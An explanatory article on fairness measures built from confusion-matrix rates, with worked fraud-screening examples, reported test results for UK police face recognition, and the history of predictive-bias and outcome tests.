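# Fairness measures from true and false positive and negative rates: gaps in TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV between groups

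## The four results of a yes-or-no prediction and the rates built from them

Group fairness measures compare how well a prediction works for different groups of people. The predictions here answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient has a disease. Such a prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and four rates summarise the results: the true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the negative predictive value (NPV). An auditor calculates a rate separately for each group, such as men and women, and looks at the gap. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, researchers in educational testing used close relatives of these measures in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the current vocabulary is newer and comes from machine learning.

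### Outcome, prediction, score and group

A benefits agency might use a screening tool to choose people for a fraud check. The true outcome, Y, is 1 for a person who has committed fraud and 0 for a person who has not. People with Y = 1 are called positives and people with Y = 0 are called negatives, with no praise or blame implied.

The tool has no access to Y. It uses the data on file to give each person a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores where fraud seems more likely, and flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. The flag is the prediction, Ŷ: 1 for a flagged person, 0 for an unflagged one. Lowering the threshold flags more fraudsters but also more honest people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe this trade-off for scores in general in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Any rate computed from the flags therefore applies only to the threshold used. Each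 person also belongs to a group, A or B.

The set-up assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. Fraud that has already happened fits this assumption well, because a flag cannot undo it. Predictions about the future fit it less well. *Classification* mentions a student who is predicted to drop out but may stay because the school steps in.

### The table for each group

The prediction and the actual outcome can combine in four ways for each person. In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they include far more fraud than a real agency would expect to find.

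| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): fraud, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN): fraud, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positives (FP): no fraud, flagged | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives (TN): no fraud, not flagged | 400 | 640 |
| All positives (TP + FN) | 500 | 200 |
| All negatives (FP + TN) | 500 | 800 |
| All flagged (TP + FP) | 500 | 320 |
| All unflagged (FN + TN) | 500 | 680 |

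A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who are positives. It is 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. Every other rate is one of the four counts divided by one of the totals.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TNR (specificity) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
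| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (TN + FP) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PPV (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| NPV | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The eight rates form four pairs that each sum to 1, so knowing one rate from each pair is enough to calculate the other four. For example, a group's FNR is 1 minus its TPR, and its FPR is 1 minus its TNR.

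The upper half of the table shows that the tool catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 20% of the honest people in both groups. The lower half shows that 80% of flags are correct in group A but only 50% in group B. This is because group B has more honest people. Wrongly flagging 20% of its 800 honest people produces 160 false positives, as many as its true positives.

Real data can show the opposite pattern. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a standard classifier on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with a good credit score as the positive outcome, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The PPVs were nearly the same, 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women, and the FNR was 0.14 for both. But the FPR was 0.70 for men and 0.55 for women, so men with bad credit were wrongly predicted to have good credit more often than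 women with bad credit.

### Two denominators

Most confusion about these measures comes from the denominator. Dividing group B's 160 false positives by its 800 honest people gives an FPR of 0.20, while dividing them by its 320 flagged people gives a false discovery rate of 0.50. So a fifth of the honest people are flagged and half of the flagged people are honest, and either figure could be taken for how often the tool wrongly accuses someone. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing predictors, distinguishes the two rates by stating for each error rate whether the divisor is a group's predicted positives or its actual negatives.

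TPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the chance of a flag given fraud, and PPV is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the chance of fraud given a flag. *Classification* describes going from one to the other as swapping event and condition. The two rates are equal only when the number of actual positives matches the number of flagged people. Group A has 500 of each, so its TPR and PPV are both 0.80, and someone who looked only at group A could confuse the two rates without noticing.

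The rates are still connected, because both describe the same true positives. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, write the connection as an identity, which for the true positives reads

TPR × base rate = PPV × selection rate,

where the selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the tool flags. Both sides equal the share of the whole group who are true positives. In group B that is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16.

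Specialists sometimes confuse the denominators too. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives the right formula for NPV, but its verbal definition divides by "all negative cases", which would make it the TNR (0.80 in group B, where the NPV is 0.94). *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) explains the FPR as a count of negative predictions among people who are truly positive, which describes the FNR. The credit-scoring example in *Classification* contains much the same error. These are errors of wording in otherwise careful works, but they are a good reason to check the numerator and denominator of any quoted rate before relying on its name.

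### Expressing a gap

The simplest way to measure a gap between two groups is to subtract one group's rate from the other's. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, call this the most common form. A criterion holds when the difference is zero. In the fraud example, the PPV gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and the TPR gap is 0. The alternative is to divide one rate by the other, so that 1 means equality. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) defines all its group measures as ratios. The PPV ratio in the example is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, or 0.625 if the division is reversed.

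When a gap is measured as a ratio, it can look trivial or serious depending on which rate the auditor picks. Suppose a fraud-detection tool has a TPR of 0.95 in one group and 0.90 in another. The ratio is 1.06, close to equality. The matching FNRs are 0.05 and 0.10, with a ratio of 2, so fraudsters in the second group escape detection twice as often. An advantage of using differences is that the gap is 0.05 in size for either rate, because each rate is 1 minus the other.

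The TPR ratio and the FNR ratio can also change in opposite directions, so that one suggests the gap between groups is shrinking and the other suggests it is growing. Suppose an earlier version of the tool had TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70. Between the versions, the TPR ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.06, while the FNR ratio rose from 1.5 to 2. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, an essay on health statistics, treats this as a general tendency. As an outcome becomes more or less common, the relative difference in that outcome and the relative difference in its opposite tend to change in opposite directions. The essay objects to arbitrarily picking one of the two ratios, because the same forces produce both. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) points out that differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions when a disease becomes more or less common in both populations.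 In the fraud example, the difference halved from 0.10 to 0.05, while the FNR ratio grew.

When error rates are very small, a small difference between groups can produce a large ratio. A tool with FNRs of 0.001 and 0.004 for two groups has a ratio of 4, and a tool with FNRs of 0.20 and 0.30 has a ratio of 1.5, yet the first is far better for both groups. The US standards agency NIST raised this problem in its work on face recognition and other biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. However, reporting only the difference of 0.003 may hide a fourfold risk, which matters a great deal if the error is serious. No formula settles whether to use the ratio or the difference, but publishing each group's rate beside the summary lets readers calculate whichever measure was left out.

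When there are more than two groups, evaluators must also decide how to summarize the many gaps in one number. Lum and colleagues list the formulas in use, including the largest rate minus the smallest, the largest divided by the smallest, the largest deviation from the average, and the average deviation. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, builds its "equalized odds difference" from the largest-minus-smallest gap in TPR and the same gap in FPR. Its general difference function can also compute the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. For biometric systems, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) includes methods based on the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean, and on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics.

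These summaries give different values. For example, if three groups have 500, 200 and 50 positives and TPRs of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60, the largest-minus-smallest gap is 0.20. The largest distance from the overall TPR, which depends mostly on the larger groups, is 0.19. The largest distance from the simple average of the three rates is 0.13.

### Observational measures and selection rates

All of these rates and gaps are observational, meaning that anyone can compute them from the joint distribution of prediction, true outcome and group membership alone. With two groups, the eight counts in the top four rows of the fraud table give that distribution. Hardt and colleagues call measures with this property "oblivious". *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines "observational" slightly more widely, so that a criterion may also use the features, the data about each person that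 feed the prediction. The rates and gaps take no account of how the tool arrives at its scores or why the groups differ. If one tool relied on payment records and another on postcodes, but both produced the same eight counts, every gap would be identical.

A comparison of selection rates is observational as well, but it uses less. It needs only predictions and groups, with no outcomes at all, whereas TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV cannot be computed without knowing who really is a positive. In the fraud example the selection rates are 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B. They differ although TPR and FPR are equal, because

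selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

and p differs. Equal selection rates would also rule out a perfect tool, as Garg and colleagues note for any case with unequal base rates: a tool that flagged all the fraudsters and nobody else would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Selection rates are also where ratios have a legal connection. Hardt and colleagues discuss a formal version of the "80% rule" on discriminatory effects, which asks whether one group's rate of acceptance is at most 0.8 times the other's.

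### Names for the same criteria

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal in every group. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the terminology has improved little since. Some criteria have several names, but it is more confusing when one name refers to two criteria. "Predictive parity" means equal PPV in Verma and Rubin, but equal PPV and equal NPV in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide*. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) uses "equality of opportunity" for what Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds, although they use "equality of opportunity" for a narrower criterion.

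| Equal in every group | Usual name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| TPR (and so FNR) | Equal opportunity | False negative error rate balance (Verma and Rubin) |
| FPR (and so TNR) | Predictive equality | False positive error rate balance (Verma and Rubin) |
| TPR and FPR | Equalised odds | Error rate balance; separation; disparate mistreatment; conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| PPV | Predictive parity | Outcome test (Verma and Rubin); positive predictive parity (Gao and Gronsbell) |
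| PPV and NPV | Parity of both predictive values | Overall predictive parity; conditional use accuracy equality; sufficiency |
| Share of positives at each score s, which must equal s | Calibration within groups | Well-calibration (Garg and colleagues) |
| Selection rate | Demographic parity | Statistical parity; group fairness; independence |

"Equal opportunity" also depends on which outcome the analyst codes as 1. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that equal TPRs give creditworthy people in both groups the same chance of getting credit. In fraud screening, equal TPRs mean that fraudsters in both groups run the same risk of a check, and the rate that matters to honest people is the FPR. Recoding honesty as Y = 1 and the absence of a flag as Ŷ = 1 would swap TPR with TNR and PPV with NPV without changing any decision.

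## Error rates compared across groups

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in 2016, with decisions such as lending, hiring and college admission in mind. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B).

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal TPRs and also equal FPRs, the rates of positive predictions among people with Y = 0. The fraud tool meets both criteria, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in each group. Zafar and colleagues made a parallel proposal in 2017. They called unequal misclassification rates "disparate mistreatment" and built a requirement for equal rates into the training of the classifier, whereas Hardt and colleagues adjust a predictor after training.

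### Independence given the outcome

Formally, equalised odds means that prediction and group are independent, conditional on the true outcome. Someone who already knows whether a person committed fraud learns nothing more about the flag from the person's group, and nothing more about the group from the flag. Of the 700 fraudsters in the example, 500 (71%) belong to group A. Group A also accounts for 71% of the flagged fraudsters (400 of 560) and 71% of the unflagged ones (100 of 140). In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) class equalised odds as "associative" because it concerns statistical dependence between variables, not cause and effect.

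For yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, this definition requires only equal TPRs and equal FPRs. It is stricter when the prediction is a score. A score satisfies equalised odds if its distribution among fraudsters is the same in both groups, and its distribution among honest people is also the same in both groups. Every threshold then gives equal TPRs and equal FPRs, so the agency could move its threshold without opening a gap. Equal rates at a single threshold are a much weaker condition, since the rates may differ at other thresholds.

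The definition also covers outcomes with more than two values. Suppose the agency's cases were either correct claims, honest mistakes or fraud, and the tool predicted one of the three. Equalised odds would require the predictions for each true category to split in the same proportions in both groups. This takes six equalities instead of two, because two shares can vary freely in each of the three categories. A tool that classified honest mistakes as fraud more often in group B would violate equalised odds, even if it recognised real fraud equally well in both groups.

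### Why compare error rates

One reason to use equalised odds is that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. If the tool flagged every fraudster and nobody else, its TPR would be 1 and its FPR 0 in both groups, whatever the base rates. Requiring equal selection rates would rule out such a tool whenever base rates differ. But a useless tool that flags nobody also satisfies equalised odds, since its TPR and FPR are 0 in every group. The criterion therefore has to be combined with some accuracy requirement.

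Hardt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dwork and others, describe another fault of equal selection rates. A decision-maker can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. For example, the agency could use its tool to flag 320 people in group B and pick 320 names at random in group A. Both selection rates would be 0.32, but the TPR would be 0.80 in group B and about 0.32 in group A, and the FPR would be 0.20 in group B and about 0.32 in group A. Comparing error rates shows this difference. It can also arise unintentionally, when there is little training data for one of the groups.

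Withholding group membership from a tool does not remove the need to measure its errors, because other data about a person often reveal the group. Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding.

### The criteria on a ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's TPR on the vertical axis against its FPR on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the tool flags nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everybody. A score that is no better than guessing follows the diagonal between these points, while a good one rises steeply towards the top left corner.

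Each group has its own curve. The table gives three invented points on each of the fraud tool's curves, including the one for the threshold used so far.

| Threshold | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | (0.05, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.50) | TPR only |
| Original | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.80) | Both |
| Looser | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.45, 0.90) | FPR only |

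Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on the graph, while equalised odds requires them to be at the same point. For the score itself to satisfy equalised odds, the two curves must coincide and each threshold must fall at the same place on both. The fraud score does not satisfy it, because the groups are at the same point only at the original threshold.

Two groups can also share an ROC curve while a given threshold falls at a different point on it for each group. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" but not "identical", and a separate threshold for each group is then enough to achieve equalised odds. If the curves meet only at their two ends, separate thresholds can achieve it only by flagging everybody or nobody, so any other solution needs some randomness. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because, as long as the curves are continuous, some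 pair of thresholds will give both groups any chosen true positive rate.

The curves also show why equalised odds is said to penalise the decision-maker for poor prediction. At the stricter threshold, the agency catches half the fraudsters in each group, but it wrongly flags 25 of the 500 honest people in group A and 80 of the 800 in group B. To match the groups at that TPR, the agency would have to accept group B's higher FPR of 0.10 in group A too. In general, the best performance available under equalised odds is the lower of the two curves at each FPR. The agency therefore cannot gain from predicting well in one group alone, which gives it a reason to collect better data on the other.

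Honest members of group A would also bear some of the burden. Raising the group's FPR to 0.10 means checking 50 of them instead of 25, and they gain nothing from it. The incentive argument works best if the agency responds by improving its predictions for group B instead of accepting worse ones for group A.

### Which error matters to whom

At the stricter threshold, the fraud tool satisfies equal opportunity, yet an honest person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Equal opportunity does not constrain the FPR, so it does not protect honest people from this disparity. Hardt and colleagues had benefits such as loans in mind, where leaving out the FPR means not requiring equal approval rates among people who would default.

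Which rate to compare depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag brings help, the more serious mistake is to miss someone who needs it, so TPR is the rate to compare. In medical screening, the standard example, a lower TPR in one group means that a larger share of its sick members are missed. TPR would also be the rate to compare if the benefits agency used a tool to find people it had underpaid. If a flag brings suspicion or punishment, the more serious mistake is to flag a negative, so the rate to compare is TNR, or equivalently FPR.

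False positives and false negatives often both matter. A false positive in screening can lead to an invasive follow-up test, and a fraud tool that misses most fraud in one group is unfair to people in other groups whose fraud it catches. Equalised odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups, is the natural criterion in these cases, but it is harder to meet than a criterion that equalises only one.

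An error can also harm someone other than the person being classified. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers police cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Passers-by who are not on the list may worry about false alerts, and those who are on it may be recognised at different rates depending on their group. A false alert can also wrongly record someone on the watchlist as present when they are elsewhere. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, considers false alerts generally more serious for the people affected than missed identifications, so it concentrates on false alerts for passers-by who are not on the list.

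### Gaps measured in police face searches

UK police also try to identify unknown suspects after a crime by comparing still images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system reports around 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of a Cognitec search algorithm on photographs of 401 volunteers. The test database held about 180,000 police custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's picture was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not. The TPR here is the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person as one of the top two matches, with a similarity score above the threshold. The FPR is the share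 of the second set that returned anyone above the threshold.

| Person searched for | TPR at 0.90 | TPR at 0.80 | FPR at 0.80 | FPR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

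At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives for any group, but its TPR was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. All three differences were statistically significant. At 0.80, the TPRs were within one percentage point of each other, so equal opportunity nearly held. But the FPR was 9.9% for Black women and close to zero for White men and women, a gap that an auditor who checked only equal opportunity would have missed.

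Looking at ethnicity alone would also have hidden much of the gap. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, an average of very different rates for women and men.

On these figures, using a separate threshold for each group would not fully close the gap. At a threshold of 0.75, White volunteers had a TPR of 99.1% and an FPR of 2.4%. At 0.80, Black volunteers had almost the same TPR, 99.2%, but an FPR of 5.5%. The ROC curve for White volunteers is therefore higher in this region.

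The table groups results by the person searched for, but a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore also counted who was the top wrong match. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these matches were Black women and 4% were White men. When it reweighted the searches to reflect arrests, which are mostly of White men, the shares were 9% and 29%. So the mix of people the police search for can affect who is wrongly matched more than the algorithm's own gaps do.

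These FPRs do not apply directly to real searches, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and a larger database offers more chances of a false match. The *Summary* reports that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It also acknowledges that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but gives no FPRs for the police setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

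The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has since bought a replacement from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same volunteers' photographs. For thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the TPR was 100% and the FPR 0% in every group, so the algorithm met equalised odds as a perfect predictor would. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the TPR differed between groups, at 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and promises it to forces from 2027. The test supports that description for a range of thresholds and for photographs of generally good quality, but CCTV images are often of lower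 quality.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps persist in the US standards agency's latest face recognition tests of one-to-one matching, which checks whether two images show the same person.

### Gaps measured in live face recognition

The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of live recognition used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times among the crowds. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the TPR ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They were also partly due to where people walked. More Black volunteers attended on the day with the best recognition conditions, when the overall TPR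 was 93%, compared with 84% on the worst day.

At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. The laboratory rated the system equitable at this threshold because no gap was significant, though it also said that there were too few false alerts to reveal one. The gap in FPR was clear at lower thresholds. At 40, the system wrongly matched Black volunteers who were not on the watchlist far more often than White volunteers (an FPR of 7.0% against 0.3%). It also correctly recognised Black volunteers who were on the list more often (a TPR of 97.4% against 94.2%).

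The laboratory also accepts a significant gap if its consequences are small enough. It uses guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that false alerts should generally affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) of the people who pass the cameras and are not on the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the expected FPR for Black women is 0.267% with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, which is above that limit, and 0.027% with a watchlist of 1,800, which is below it. Shortening the list reduces every group's FPR by the same factor, so the rate for Black women stays about 4.5 times the rate for Black men.

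## Predictive values compared across groups

Error rates start from the true outcome, which an investigator opening a flagged person's file does not yet know. The investigator's question is how likely the flag is to be right. The PPV answers it, and predictive parity requires the same answer in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B).

For lending, *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) describes predictive parity as equal repayment rates across groups among people who receive loans. The fraud tool fails this criterion because 80% of its flags are correct in group A and only 50% in group B.

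### Parity of both predictive values

Predictive parity places no condition on the people the tool does not flag. A stricter criterion, parity of both predictive values, also requires equal NPVs. A second version of the fraud tool meets this criterion for the same people, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 480 | 160 |
| False positives | 120 | 40 |
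| False negatives | 20 | 40 |
| True negatives | 380 | 760 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NPV | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In group B, the new version catches the same number of fraudsters as the old one but wrongly flags 40 honest people instead of 160. In group A, it catches 80 more fraudsters and wrongly flags 20 more honest people.

The true outcome and the group are now independent, conditional on the prediction. This condition is called sufficiency, and it is equalised odds with the outcome and the prediction swapped. Among people with the same prediction, the chance of fraud does not depend on group. Group A accounts for 75% of the flagged people (600 of 800), and for the same share of the flagged fraudsters (480 of 640) and of the flagged honest people (120 of 160). Among unflagged people, it accounts for a third of the fraudsters and a third of the honest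 people.

Equal predictive values leave the agency no choice about how many people to flag. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the identity

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × (1 − NPV).

With a PPV of 0.80 and an NPV of 0.95, the selection rate must be 0.60 in group A, where the base rate is 0.50, and 0.20 in group B, where the base rate is 0.20. The agency therefore flags three times as large a share of group A as of group B, although fraud is only two and a half times as common in group A. The identity also makes the base rate a weighted average of the PPV (0.80) and one minus the NPV (0.05), so no tool could achieve these two predictive values in a group where only 3% of people commit fraud.

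The error rates now differ widely. An honest person in group A is almost five times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, and a fraudster in group B is five times as likely to be missed as one in group A. When base rates differ between groups, any imperfect tool with equal predictive values will have some gap in error rates.

### Why a flag should mean the same

With the first version of the tool, investigators would soon notice that half of the flagged cases in group B were false positives, compared with a fifth in group A. They would have a sound reason to open group A files first, or to ask for more evidence before acting on a flag in group B. Either habit would make group membership part of the decision, even if the tool never used it. The second version gives them no such reason, although an investigator who already distrusts one group could still treat flags in that group more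 harshly.

Predictive parity also excludes some useless tools that satisfy equalised odds. If the agency flagged half of each group at random, TPR and FPR would both be 0.50 in each group, which satisfies equalised odds. But the PPV of random flagging equals the base rate, so it would be 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B. Predictive parity does not guarantee a good tool either. Starting from the first version, the agency could achieve it by wrongly flagging another 300 honest people in group A, which would lower that group's PPV to 0.50.

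The moral assumptions behind predictive parity are open to dispute. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, analyse each group criterion by asking who has an equal claim to good treatment and what counts as a benefit or harm. Equal opportunity assigns equal claims to people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who would repay a loan, while predictive parity assigns them to people who received the same decision. If a fraud check harms honest people more than guilty ones, and each of these harms is the same in both groups, predictive parity means that flagged people in each group suffer the same harm on average.

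That average doesn't show how many honest people get flagged. In the second version of the example, 20% of the flagged people in each group are honest, but the tool flags 120 of the 500 honest people in group A and only 40 of the 800 in group B. Honest people in group A therefore have little reason to be satisfied with equal PPVs.

### Predictive bias in educational tests

The idea that a prediction should mean the same in every group is older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the public began to ask whether admission and employment tests discriminated illegally. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Cleary's method fits one regression line to all students to predict a later result, such as college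 grades, from test scores. The test is biased for a group if the line consistently predicts too high or too low a result for its members. Predictions that are too low come closest to the ordinary sense of "unfair", because they make students look weaker than they turn out to be.

Cleary applied the definition to SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias against Black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this does not show that the SAT was unbiased, because the grades may have been more biased than the SAT.

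Cleary's definition concerns the average result at each score and involves no pass mark. Over the next decade, other researchers turned to the decisions that colleges and employers make with tests. In 1971, Einhorn and Bass compared groups by how likely people exactly at the pass mark were to succeed. Linn's 1973 criterion, which is predictive parity, required the same share of people at or above the pass mark to succeed in each group. In 1976, Petersen and Novick extended this to people below the pass mark, which gave parity of both predictive values. Linn defined predictive parity without advocating it, and Petersen and Novick rejected parity of both values because they thought it required unusual circumstances.

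The change was partly in purpose. Cleary asked whether the test itself was sound, since a testing company cannot foresee every college's pass mark. Linn took the test as given and judged a particular use of it. A test that meets one standard can fail the other.

### Outcome tests in economics

Economists have also used equal PPVs as a test for prejudice in human decisions. Comparing how often a bank approves applicants from each group, even after adjusting for differences such as income and savings, may mislead if the loan officer saw information that the researcher cannot. Gary Becker's outcome test, first proposed in 1957, instead compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay their loans. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain that if Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the bank has apparently been lending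 only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants.

The inference is reversed for police searches, where a lower hit rate (the share of searches that find something illegal) for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker grounds. The repayment rate and the hit rate are both PPVs if a loan is treated as a prediction of repayment and a search as a prediction of contraband. But Becker's test treats a PPV gap as a possible sign of a double standard, whereas predictive parity aims for no gap. A gap can be misleading, because PPVs can differ under a single standard when risk is distributed differently within the groups.

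Researchers have since used outcome tests on hiring, academic publishing and elections as well as lending, but the tests have been especially prominent in criminal justice. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) combined the outcome test with a model of behaviour and applied it to traffic searches in Maryland. Police there searched Black and White motorists at different rates, but the data were consistent with no racial prejudice.

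*Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency* notes that police search Black and Hispanic motorists more often than White ones, yet find contraband equally or less often. In Texas, highway patrol troopers varied in how often they searched, and their search rates were unrelated to their hit rates. If search rates do not affect hit rates, troopers could search every group at the same rate, carry out as many searches as before and find more contraband. Even equal hit rates would therefore not have shown that the extra searches of minority motorists were needed to find contraband.

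### Calibration within groups

Predictive parity applies to a yes-or-no prediction. Calibration within groups applies to the score behind that prediction, and requires that, in every group, a fraction s of the people with score s are positives. For example, in both group A and group B, 60% of the people who score 0.60 must be fraudsters.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly weaker condition than calibration. Each score must correspond to the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, but the score need not equal that chance. This suits tools that give scores from 1 to 10. Garg and colleagues note that the two conditions differ only in how the scores are labelled. If 30% of the people who score 4 in each group are positives, relabelling that score as 0.30 makes it calibrated.

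The weaker condition is an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where an instrument that meets it is considered free from predictive bias. Chouldechova reports early findings on a risk assessment used by US federal courts after conviction, which suggested that its scores had the same meaning across racial groups but not for men and women.

A calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs once the agency sets a threshold. Suppose the fraud tool gives only three scores, each perfectly calibrated in both groups.

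| Score | Group A: people (fraudsters) | Group B: people (fraudsters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 (360) | 60 (54) |
| 0.60 | 200 (120) | 180 (108) |
| 0.05 | 400 (20) | 760 (38) |
| All above a threshold of 0.50 | 600 (480) | 240 (162) |

The PPV is 480 / 600 = 0.80 in group A and 162 / 240 = 0.675 in group B. The PPVs differ because the flag covers two scores, and two-thirds of the flagged people in group A have the higher score, compared with a quarter in group B. The NPV is 0.95 in both groups, but only because everyone below the threshold has the same score.

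A score that satisfies equalised odds avoids this problem because it gives equal error rates at every threshold. By contrast, Benger and Ligett stress that even a score equal to each person's true probability will generally violate parity of both predictive values after a single threshold is applied. To fix this, they give an algorithm that finds the most accurate decision rule with equal predictive values. The rule uses each person's score and group, and it may have to decide some cases at random.

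In the three-score example, the agency could raise group B's PPV to 0.80 by flagging only 30 of the 180 people who score 0.60, chosen at random, but the group's NPV would then fall to 0.86. To equalise both values, it could instead keep all the existing flags and add 120 randomly chosen people from group A who score 0.05. About six of them would be fraudsters, so group A's PPV would fall to 486 / 720 = 0.675 while its NPV stayed at 0.95. Both predictive values would then match across the groups, but the agency would also check about 114 more honest people whose scores were very low.

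Predictive parity does not imply calibration either. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores 0.70 or 0.90, and each group has equal numbers of people at the two scores. In group A, 70% of people who score 0.70 and 90% of those who score 0.90 are fraudsters. In group B, 80% are fraudsters at both scores. The PPV is 0.80 in both groups, but the scores are miscalibrated for group B, and an investigator would find no more fraud there by checking the highest scores first.

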